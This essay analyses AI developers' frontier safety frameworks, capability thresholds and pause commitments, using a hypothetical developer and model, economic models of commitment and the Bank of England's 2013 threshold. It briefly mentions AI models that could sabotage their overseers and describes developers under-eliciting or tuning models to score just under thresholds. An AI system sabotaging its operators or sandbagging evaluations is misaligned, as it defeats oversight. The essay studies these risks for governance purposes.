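# How public capability thresholds and pause commitments in AI frameworks get tested and reinterpreted

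## What capability thresholds and pause commitments are

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it assesses and responds to severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or AI systems that sabotage the people who run them. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, each of which describes a dangerous ability and sets out the developer's response once a model has it. The response may be required security, deployment or monitoring safeguards. It may also be a pause commitment, a promise to stop or delay training, internal use or release until those safeguards are in place.

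The promise is conditional: if a model can do X, the developer will have Y in place or stop. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, called such promises "conditional, or if-then, commitments" when it looked back on its first two and a half years with such a policy. The form suited people who had to write rules for abilities that did not exist yet. In 2023 language models were little more than chat interfaces, and safeguards fit for a model that can plan a weapons programme would have been absurd for them. A condition lets a developer put off such safeguards until the ability arrives. It also means that keeping the promise becomes much more burdensome after the developer has made it, a problem that economists have studied in other settings.

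### Origins

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It credited the idea to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic claims some credit for this because both companies adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". The gaps of about three months for OpenAI and eight for Google DeepMind fit the claim, though it is Anthropic's own account of its influence.

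Also in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, brokered by the British and South Korean governments, at an AI summit in Seoul. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no measure could keep the risk below the threshold. On paper, this made the pause commitment close to an industry norm, but the companies set their own thresholds and nobody had the power to enforce them.

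### From threat to decision

In a hypothetical case, a developer called Marlow has trained a model called Heron. Marlow's procedure copies Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 but which sets out every step explicitly.

Marlow's staff start by imagining someone with an undergraduate science degree, some money and a year to spare who wants to make a biological weapon but doesn't know how. They then write a capability threshold for that threat. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy such weapons. An appendix added a measure of how much more this person could do with full access to the model than with the online resources of 2023.

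Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment only when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo it. This meant either that the model showed a fourfold rise in Effective Compute, or that six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. Effective Compute is a measure that converts better performance into the extra training computation that would have produced it. Heron passes the fourfold mark, so Marlow gives it the full assessment. The testers use a copy without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, because a thief or a determined user could get around the refusals. They fine-tune it, give it tools and prompt it expertly. Drawing out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

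The model Heron scores 57% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Marlow had decided to act at 60%, although its biologists would start to worry about the model only at about 75%. The 15-point gap is a buffer for anything the test might have missed.

A report on the results goes to Marlow's chief executive and the officer in charge of the framework, who make the ruling, a formal decision that Heron has, has not or may have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold, and if it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Failing to rule a model out in this way is a much weaker finding than showing that it is dangerous. Anthropic expected that there might be "a substantial period" when it could not exclude the risk even though its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold. Heron is at 57, and Marlow's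 forecasters expect better prompting to add a few points before the next round of tests, so the officers cannot rule it out.

So Marlow turns to its safeguards. Anthropic called its stricter set ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3, and it had two parts. The first covered misuse: red-teamers, people whose job is to attack the system, had to show that realistic adversaries were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from it. The second covered theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by criminals, terrorist groups or corporate spies, but not by state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic. Marlow also has to check that Heron has not already reached the next threshold. It sends a second report to the same two officers.

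If the safeguards pass, Marlow releases Heron. If they fail, several steps remain before anything an outsider would call stopping. Anthropic's officers could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking answers on one subject or moving the weights to an isolated network. Only if those measures failed would the company withdraw the model from users or delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable as that one until the security half of ASL-3 was in place, even if the misuse half was not ready. Anthropic thought that its stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary". The "or we stop" condition is therefore a last resort, which Marlow reaches only after its own officers have ruled against the company more than once.

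### Where pressure can enter

Suppose Marlow has promised Heron to a large customer by March. That promise can skew the outcome at four points in the chain.

The most obvious is measurement. Marlow's staff choose the tests, decide how long to spend on elicitation and decide when to stop. Even choices made in good faith can skew the results. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, where testers let a model try a task several times and keep the best attempt. It judged the risk of having substantially understated the models' abilities to be low. Better tests do not always settle the matter. Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were too limited to show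 that the risk was high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. When the evidence is this unclear, a tired team with a launch date can find reasonable grounds for choosing the convenient answer.

The wording of a threshold can also be ambiguous. "Significant" help does not specify how much help counts, and even phrases that look numerical can have more than one meaning. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic later acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers, and clarified that it meant the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and efficiency each triple,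 for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily produce anywhere near that much progress, so a company could reach the productivity threshold long before the progress threshold.

When a threshold can be read in more than one way, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy leaves the decision to the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. Outsiders with good access can still reach a different view. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July 2026 was low, but called it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. However, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking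 that the models had not crossed it, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

A framework's scope determines which models and uses it covers. Marlow might keep Heron in-house for its own engineers and argue that a framework about releases does not apply. Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports cover every publicly deployed model and any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. They cover other internal models only if Anthropic, which writes the reports, determines that those models could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those of models in earlier reports.

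Lastly, Marlow may accept that Heron has crossed the threshold but dispute the consequence. It may argue over whether the interim measures are really as good as the missing safeguards, or whether a pause is still sensible if a rival is about to release something similar. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic included an escape clause, a provision stating in advance when it might set a commitment aside. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections and so put the world at serious risk, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, since its models would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. An escape clause that depends on what rivals do is a competitor clause, and the reasoning behind it is the marginal-risk argument.

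### Edge testing and reinterpretation

Developers under pressure have two main ways to avoid a commitment without openly breaking it. One is edge testing, in which a developer goes as close to the threshold as the wording allows, or arranges scope, timing or measurement so that a model never formally reaches it. Suppose Marlow is planning Heron's successor and knows that a fourfold rise in Effective Compute would trigger another full round of tests. It stops training at 3.8 times and releases the model after five months. Marlow has followed every rule, but nobody finds out what the new model can do. Edge testing is hard to prove because outsiders can't tell Marlow apart from a company that ran out of budget at 3.8 times.

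A developer reinterprets a commitment when it changes what the commitment requires, either by reading the same words differently or by amending them. If biology graduates do far better at weapons-related tasks with Heron's help, Marlow's officers could decide that "basic technical backgrounds" was never meant to include people with laboratory training, making the result irrelevant. They could also rewrite the phrase in the next version. Amendments to Anthropic's policy are visible because the company publishes each new version with a log of changes. A new reading can go unnoticed for longer. Under version 2.2, if the text proved unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic was to follow the judgement of its officer or chief executive and "aim to clarify" the text in the next update, by which time the model might already be on sale.

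In the simpler case of an open breach, Marlow rules that Heron has crossed the threshold, admits that the safeguards are missing and releases Heron anyway. Small breaches occur, and developers sometimes report them. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline.

Justified revision is harder to separate from the rest, because it also changes the words. A framework written in 2023 is bound to contain mistakes, and a developer that never corrected them would end up running useless tests. A revision is easier to justify if the reason for it would have been good before anyone knew which model it would let through. It also helps if the developer makes the change well before that model arrives and explains what protection it gives up. Anthropic's response to its late evaluations is a mixed case by these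 standards. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, on the ground that the shorter interval produced rushed and poorer tests. That reason is sensible, but the change also relaxed the rule the company had just failed to meet.

### Anthropic's version in force in late 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Zinner still treated it as current in mid-November. This version has four thresholds. For each, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

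| Threshold in version 3.4 | What the AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Maintain or improve on ASL-3 protections |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response |
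| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, given wide access and heavy reliance on them | Describe capabilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk in Risk Reports |
| Automated research and development | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or plausibly account for much of a doubling in the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research, full logs of critical development work, alignment assessments, stronger internal red-teaming and external review |

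The right-hand column does not include a pause. Anthropic put its commitments to delay in an appendix about competitors, and they apply only to "highly capable" models, its term for those past the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can already make such an argument, it will delay until it matches their precautions. Neither promise covers a model that crosses only a weapons threshold, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

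These conditions may soon matter. Zinner reports that Anthropic said in a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on what it expects from future models. The company was still "evaluating the implications".

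## Why a promise to stop is hard to keep, in models from monetary economics

A promise is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to make beforehand but no longer the best one to keep later. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a well-meaning government can face this problem. In one of their examples, the government doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain, so its policy is not to pay for dams or levees there. If people believed that, they wouldn't build. But they can see that once the houses are there, protecting them will be worth the money, so they build anyway, and the army's engineers then put up the levees.

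The government makes the best decision open to it at every point and still gets a result that a law against building on the plain would have prevented. Kydland and Prescott traced the trouble to one missing term. Suppose a government sets policies p₁ and p₂ in two periods, citizens respond with decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. Citizens look ahead, so a government planning in advance should count the effect of p₂ on x₁. Its condition for the best p₂ then includes this term:

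(∂x₁/∂p₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The first factor is how much citizens change their early decisions when they expect a different later policy, and the bracket is how much those early decisions matter to society. By the second period, x₁ is in the past, so a government that chooses again leaves out the whole term. Unless the term is zero, the government will want a different policy from the one it planned.

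Marlow, the hypothetical developer of Heron, is in a similar position. When it publishes its promise to pause, legislators may put off a stricter law, cautious researchers may take jobs there and rivals may copy the promise. By the time Heron crosses the threshold, Marlow already has most of these benefits, but it still has to bear the burden of pausing. Kydland and Prescott stressed that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" to go back on their plans. If Marlow drops the promise, that alone is poor evidence that the promise was insincere when made.

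*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as a course of action that someone cannot abandon, or can abandon only at a significant loss. A commitment is credible when others believe the person will follow through. By this definition, a published framework is a commitment only to the extent that the developer would lose something by breaking it. If the framework is voluntary, the main thing the developer could lose is its reputation.

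### How strict a rule reputation can enforce

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out how much a reputation can do for a central bank. In each period the bank chooses an inflation rate, π, after the public has formed its expectation, πᵉ. The bank tries to keep the following cost as low as possible:

cost = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

The first part is the damage from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of surprise inflation, which can reduce unemployment for a while and shrinks the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon put the US public debt in 1981 at around $1 trillion, so one percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government.

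If the bank has discretion, it takes πᵉ as given. A little more inflation adds aπ to the damage and b to the benefit, so the bank stops where the two are equal, at π = b/a. The public can do the same calculation and expects b/a from the start. The inflation then surprises no one and brings no benefit, but it still does b²/(2a) of damage to society.

A rule of zero inflation would reduce the cost to zero if people believed it. But if they did, the bank could surprise them by inflating at b/a, which would lower the cost further, to −b²/2a. Barro and Gordon call this gain of b²/2a the temptation. They assume that a bank that cheats loses the public's trust for one period, during which everyone expects inflation of b/a. The bank's loss in that period is also b²/2a, but it comes later, so they multiply it by a discount factor, q, which lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for an impatient bank. They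 call the result, q × b²/2a, the enforcement. Since q is below 1, the enforcement is always smaller than the temptation, so nobody believes the bank will keep inflation at zero.

The bank can do better by announcing a rule that is less strict. For an announced rate π, the two quantities become:

temptation = (a/2)(b/a − π)²

enforcement = q(a/2)[(b/a)² − π²]

Both fall as π rises, because a looser rule leaves less to gain by cheating and less to lose. The strictest rule that the bank will keep is the one at which they are equal. The square bracket factors into (b/a − π)(b/a + π), so one factor of (b/a − π) cancels from each side, along with a/2. That leaves b/a − π = q(b/a + π), which gives:

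π* = (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q)

If a = 1 and b = 2, discretion produces 2% inflation. The lowest inflation a bank can credibly promise is about 0.11% if it is patient (q = 0.9) and about 0.67% if it is impatient (q = 0.5).

| Announced inflation (%) | Temptation | Enforcement, q = 0.9 | Enforcement, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 1.800 | 1.000 |
| 0.105 | 1.795 | 1.795 | 0.997 |
| 0.667 | 0.889 | 1.600 | 0.889 |
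| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the impatient central bank announces 0.67% inflation, inflation is 0.67% and the loss to society is about 0.22. If it announces zero, the public expects it to cheat, and inflation ends up at 2%, with a loss of 2. The public will not believe a rule stricter than reputation can enforce, and such a rule can leave everyone worse off than a laxer one would have.

Pressure makes it harder to promise low inflation credibly. Barro and Gordon expect q to fall in a war because the government cares more about the present, and b to rise because it badly needs money. Both changes raise the lowest inflation rate the bank can credibly promise, just when the public would most like to rely on the promise.

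The exact limit depends on how long the public distrusts the bank after a broken promise, which Barro and Gordon assume. If trust came back at once, there would be no enforcement. If it never came back, the loss would recur in every later period, and the q in the enforcement formula would become q/(1 − q). Even a zero-inflation rule would then hold for any q of at least 0.5. Permanent punishment looks ideal in the basic model because nobody has to carry it out. It looks less attractive if inflation depends partly on luck, since the public will sometimes punish a bank that kept its word. Barro and Gordon admit that they cannot say which length of punishment would prevail.

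### Delegation, contracts and overrides

Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules because everyone can tell when a policymaker departs from them. They also suggested that Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that would take effect only after a two-year delay, so that nobody could change them to suit the moment. But a fixed rule does not account for emergencies.

Barro and Gordon's extension shows how an ideal rule would handle emergencies. Suppose a stays at 1, while b is 1 in a calm year and 3 in an emergency, with equal odds. The bank learns which kind of year it is before it acts, but the public has to form its expectations before then. If enforcement were no problem, the best rule would set inflation at b minus its average of 2, divided by a, which gives 1% inflation in an emergency and 1% deflation in a calm year. The deflation does harm, but it keeps expected inflation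 at zero, so the bank can still surprise the public in an emergency, when a surprise is most valuable. Barro and Gordon describe this as building credibility when doing so is least harmful, in order to draw on it later.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed handing the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In Barro and Gordon's notation, this banker behaves as though *a* were larger. With an *a* of 5, she chooses 0.2% in a calm year and 0.6% in an emergency, so average inflation drops from 2% to 0.4%. But she also responds less in an emergency. In Rogoff's model, this causes bigger swings in employment after large supply shocks, such as a jump in the oil price. He concluded that the ideal banker's extra weight on inflation is large but finite, and in this example the best weight is exactly 5.

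Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, changed the banker's pay rather than her preferences. Suppose she loses 2 units of reward for every point of inflation. That cancels the average benefit of a surprise, so she sets inflation at b − 2, the ideal rule. The penalty per point is the same in every state of the economy, so it removes the bias without weakening her response to an emergency. Walsh found that the contract works even if the banker has private information. Somebody still has to enforce it, and an interest group could undo it by offering her a well-paid job later.

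| Arrangement | Inflation in a calm year (%) | Inflation in an emergency (%) | Average cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Fixed rule of zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banker with five times society's dislike of inflation | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Charge of 2 per point of inflation | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |

The contract performs best in this example, but it may be hard to put into practice. Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, argued that inflation targets "appear much easier to implement" than contracts. In his analysis, the best target removes the inflation bias but leaves inflation too variable, and giving the target to a conservative central banker corrects the variability as well.

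Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model adds an override to Rogoff's. The government appoints a conservative banker but can dismiss her if it accepts a penalty for doing so. After a small shock, dismissal isn't worth the penalty, so she sets the policy she prefers. After an extreme shock, dismissal would be worth it, so she gives way before the government acts. With no penalty, the government would step in every time and discretion would return, while with a prohibitive one the banker would never give way. An escape clause in an AI framework raises the same question of how large the penalty is for invoking it. The clause in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required little more than a public acknowledgement of the risk and some lobbying.

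### What this means for a developer

Marlow's decision can be put in similar terms. Let C be what a pause would cost the company and L the value of the trust it would lose if outsiders found out that it had broken its promise. Let d be the chance that they find out, and q the discount factor as before. If only money and reputation matter, Marlow keeps the promise when:

C ≤ d × q × L

The following figures are invented. Each month of pause costs Marlow $200 million. A discovered breach would cost it $1 billion in customers, recruits and political goodwill. The chance of discovery is 0.8 and q is 0.9, so the right-hand side comes to $720 million, and Marlow will honor a pause of up to 3.6 months. If a rival launches a competing product and doubles the monthly cost, the limit falls to 1.8 months. Halving the chance of discovery instead would also lower it to 1.8 months.

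But Marlow's framework promises a pause until the safeguards are ready, however long that takes. If its security engineers need eight months, the pause will cost $1.6 billion, and Marlow would break the promise even if it were certain to be found out. Outsiders who knew all this would expect Marlow to complete a three-month pause but never start an eight-month one. They can also treat credibility as a matter of degree. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, modelled a central bank that makes the best plan it can and then abandons it with a fixed probability in each period.

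In Barro and Gordon's model, the public knows a, b and q, so nobody is fooled. But Marlow keeps its monthly losses secret, so legislators may believe a promise it has no prospect of keeping and put off a law because of it, which is worse than if they had ignored the promise.

The inequality also leaves out any wish Marlow has to avoid the harm. Barro and Gordon's central bank wants what the public wants and still can't keep a zero-inflation promise. Marlow would bear only part of the damage from a weapons attack that Heron made possible, so it has an ordinary conflict of interest as well as a time-inconsistency problem. This affects the choice of remedy. Rogoff would give the decision to someone who minds the harm more than the company does, but that would do little good if the chief executive could remove that person without consequences.

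### Limits of the analogy

A literature search found no author who applies Barro and Gordon's model, or the remedies of Rogoff, Walsh or Lohmann, to AI developers' commitments. But a growing body of theory about AI races helps show where the comparison with central banks fails.

The most damaging difference concerns measurement. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, and shoppers notice it anyway, so Barro and Gordon can assume that the public always knows whether the bank kept its word. Marlow tests Heron itself and writes the ruling. If it rules that Heron is below the threshold, there is no promise to break, so Marlow is tempted to rule that way long before anyone talks about a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Model Republic's *AI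 companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He also said he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. He is well placed to know, but he is also defending a policy he worked on.

Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, studied a central bank with private information about the state of the economy. They found that the bank should have less discretion the worse its time-inconsistency problem is, and none when the problem is severe enough. In their model, society can get the best available result with a simple cap on inflation, and everyone can see whether inflation has exceeded the cap. If only Marlow knows the capability it has reached, a bright-line capability threshold would leave its discretion intact. Walsh's contract has the same weakness and could even backfire, because a bonus for staying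 below the threshold would reward Marlow's staff for weak elicitation.

AI firms also race each other, unlike central banks. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race between two AI firms. Each firm picks a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

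Profits grow at α − β when both firms race and at only g(α − β) when both keep pace with safety research, but keeping pace carries no disaster risk. Firms that start level with each other and with safety research prefer keeping pace only if racing carries a disaster risk equivalent to a constant hazard of at least (1 − g)(α − β). Using invented numbers again, if joint racing makes profits grow by 20% a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the hazard has to be at least 10% a year. Below that, two firms that cared only about profit would rather race even if they trusted each other completely. Above it, there is a middle range in which both pacing and racing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

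The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) have a similar structure. In each round, unsafe development earns more whatever the other player does. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of not losing everything, a risk that accumulates during the race. Two safe players therefore do better than two unsafe ones only if the accumulated risk is above about 13%. If one developer puts that risk at 5% and another puts it at 20%, they could disagree about whether they face a dilemma even if they agree on everything else. This disagreement doesn't arise in Barro and Gordon's model, because the public and the central bank both know how much harm inflation does.

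Whether promises help in such a race depends on what happens to those who break them. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) has two firms choose when to release a model, with the first to market taking the larger share. If their commitments are non-binding, both firms ignore them. In his worked example, they then release at time 0.38, while the best time for society is 2.64. Credible commitments move the release to 2.40. But Qi defines a credible commitment as one whose breach others can see and will punish, so he assumes the enforcement that Barro and Gordon tried to derive.

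This paper warrants caution for other reasons too. Qi labels it "preliminary and incomplete", and it has not been peer reviewed. He treats Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause commitment as a direct confirmation of his economic model, but a single case that also fits other explanations can't confirm much. He also assumes that an AI model becomes less harmful as its quality improves, whereas capability thresholds exist because of the worry that better models can do more damage.

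*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) includes punishment in the game itself. Players can agree beforehand to develop safely, but the agreement holds only if every party accepts it. Some players honour an agreement but develop unsafely without one, much like a developer with a competitor clause. Others sign to exploit the cautious players, so the model includes sanctions for signatories who break the agreement. Because players who never sign face no sanction, this kind of agreement gives no protection against a rival that stays out.

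A rival also makes a long pause harder to sustain than a short one. In the baseline case of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause that both sides honour, but only 5.7 months after two years of compliance. The 12-month starting point is an assumption, so the decline is more informative than either number. In Barro and Gordon's model, the temptation to break a promise is on average the same in every period, whereas here the leader has more to fear from a breach by the follower the longer both sides comply.

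Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a new capability until they deploy it. The longer the capability stays hidden, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more attractive it is to abandon the slower pace.

Concern for its reputation gives a central bank a reason to keep a promise only if it will need that reputation later. Barro and Gordon note that this mechanism fails if everyone knows when the game will end. No punishment can follow a breach in the last period, so the bank will cheat then, which removes the reason to behave in the period before, and so on back to the start. Central banks can expect to be setting interest rates decades from now, but an AI developer that believes the next model will settle the race for good is close to a last period, so its reputation gives it less reason to keep a promise to pause.

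If the game ends at random, the effect is milder. A 10% chance of ending in each period would cut a q of 0.9 to 0.81, which would raise the lowest inflation rate the bank could credibly promise from 0.11% to 0.21%. On this reasoning, the risk of catastrophe weakens a promise to stop, but Fudenberg and Koh find that a high risk of disaster favours restraint.

In Barro and Gordon's model, nothing the bank does changes the chance that the game will end, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, the risk depends on how far the leading firm has run ahead of safety research, so a leader can make itself safer by slowing down. A firm that is level with a rival determined to keep racing cannot lower the risk by slowing down, because the rival will push the frontier forward anyway. Marlow's fear of a catastrophe is therefore a reason to keep its promise only if it thinks its own pause would lower the risk.

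## How published thresholds have fared in monetary and fiscal policy

Central banks and finance ministries have published numerical thresholds for decades, and several of those thresholds came under heavy pressure. Theory gives some reason to expect that precise thresholds fail because people go right up to the limit or tamper with the measurement, while loose ones fail because people reinterpret them to suit themselves.

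### Rules, standards and salami tactics

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule means before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a judge decides afterwards what counted as excessive. Rules take more work to write than standards but less work to apply each time. They also prohibit some harmless conduct and allow some harmful conduct, because nobody can foresee every case.

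If effort is the only consideration, this reasoning favours standards over detailed rules for AI. A detailed rule is worth the effort of writing when the same situation comes up thousands of times, but a developer makes only a few rulings a year, each on a model different from the last. Unlike a court judging a driver's speed, however, a developer applying a standard to its own models has a stake in the outcome and already knows which answer would be expensive.

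In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats, Schelling explained how people get around a commitment without quite challenging it. A child told not to go in the water will sit on the bank with his feet in it, since he is not yet "in". Then he stands up, then wades, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Schelling called this "salami tactics". *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the term at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi described slicing away his rivals' parties piece by piece.

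The tactic works because most commitments are ambiguous in their details. Someone can start with an intrusion too small to provoke a response, call it an accident if anyone objects and treat it as a precedent if nobody does. Schelling also described how parties reinterpret commitments. After the Berlin Wall went up, American officials argued that it had not violated any of their essential rights, an argument he did not find fully persuasive. In his examples, one party usually makes the commitment and another tests it. A developer does both, and also decides whether its own actions break the commitment.

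Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, warned in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials try to base policy on it. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If Marlow knows that a score of 60% on a laboratory test will lead to a pause, it may end up with models that score 59% for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they are.

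### The Bank of England's 7%

In August 2013 the Bank of England's interest rate was at a historic low of 0.5%, and unemployment had been around 8% since mid-2009. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets the rate, announced that it intended to keep the rate at that level at least until unemployment fell to 7%. The committee wanted to reassure households and firms that the rate would not rise early.

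The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) explains the committee's choice of statistic. The committee wanted a number that the public understands and that statisticians rarely revise by much. Economic growth did not meet the second requirement. Since 1993, first estimates had shown annual growth rising past 3% four times, and revisions removed two of those rises within six months. The latest data showed five such rises, none of which had appeared in the first estimates.

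The committee also considered the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce. It decided against this measure partly because nobody can observe it. The committee also used its estimate of the gap to forecast inflation, so if the estimate was wrong, the threshold and a safety clause based on that forecast might both fail at the same time.

The 7% was a "threshold" and not a "trigger". A trigger would have forced the committee to raise the rate as soon as unemployment reached the number, while a threshold only required it to reassess. Any of three "knockouts" would also end the guidance early:

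- The committee thought it more likely than not that inflation would be at least 2.5% in 18 to 24 months' time.
- Medium-term expectations of inflation were no longer in line with the 2% target.
- The Bank's Financial Policy Committee found that low rates posed a significant threat to financial stability that regulators could not contain by other means.

The last of these involved a separate committee, although Mark Carney, the governor of the Bank of England, chaired both. The Bank acknowledged that a threshold might have less effect than a trigger, because it left people less certain about what the Bank would do.

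Unemployment fell to 7% much sooner than the Bank of England had forecast. In August 2013 the Bank expected it to stay above 7% until summer 2016, according to City A.M.'s *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast*. The Bank's next forecast gave a two in five chance of reaching 7% in the last quarter of 2014. The Bank's *Minutes January 2014* (2014) record that, by January, economists surveyed by Reuters expected this in February 2015. *Report to the Treasury Select Committee* (Carney, 2014) dates the crossing to February 2014, about six months after the announcement.

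As unemployment approached 7%, Carney told a House of Lords committee that there was "discretion that extends beyond the 7% threshold", according to Central Banking's *Carney defends forward guidance as UK unemployment falls closer to BoE threshold*. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014) set out how that discretion would be used. The Bank would now aim to use up the economy's spare capacity, which it put at 1% to 1.5% of GDP. About half of this was the gap between the unemployment rate of 7.1% and the 6% to 6.5% the Bank thought sustainable in the medium term. Its staff had just lowered their estimate of the sustainable rate because long-term unemployment had fallen unusually fast.

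Within six months, the Bank had replaced a number anyone could look up with spare capacity, a measure close to the output gap, which it had earlier rejected as unobservable. Channel 4 (2014) criticised spare capacity at the time as vague and "certainly not independently observable".

The revision was still sensible. The Bank kept its promise not to raise interest rates before unemployment reached 7%. It had also said from the start that it would reassess at that point and that unemployment could probably fall materially lower. Employment had grown by almost half a million while productivity barely improved, so the unemployment rate no longer gave the Bank the information it had expected. Later events supported its patience. Inflation averaged about zero in 2015, and the Bank did not raise its rate above 0.5% until August 2018, when unemployment was about 4%.

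The yield on ten-year British government bonds rose by only 0.05 percentage points on news of the change, according to InvestSMART's *Carney's about-turn steers the BoE forward*. In the January survey, economists had already brought forward the date at which they expected unemployment to reach 7% without changing their forecast for the first rate rise, so they evidently understood that reaching the threshold would not automatically lead to one.

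Outsiders became confused later, when they had no number to follow. In June 2014 Carney said that rates could rise sooner than markets expected, but two weeks later he sounded much less eager to raise them. A member of Parliament's Treasury Committee compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend" (Chu, 2014, *Mark Carney behaving like 'unreliable boyfriend' over interest rate rises*).

The case is a reason not to treat every abandoned threshold as a sign of bad faith. The Bank had no profit at stake, chose its statistic carefully and still replaced it within six months. In September 2014 Carney told Parliament that the guidance issued in February was "an expectation, not a promise". A developer whose framework requires only a reassessment at a threshold has likewise promised nothing beyond that reassessment.

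### The Federal Reserve's 6.5%

The US Federal Reserve had used the same device first. In December 2012, when unemployment was 7.7%, it said it would keep its interest rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, with inflation conditions much like those the Bank of England later adopted. *The MPC's Forward Guidance* (2013), a blog post from the day of the British announcement, described the Bank of England as catching up with the Federal Reserve.

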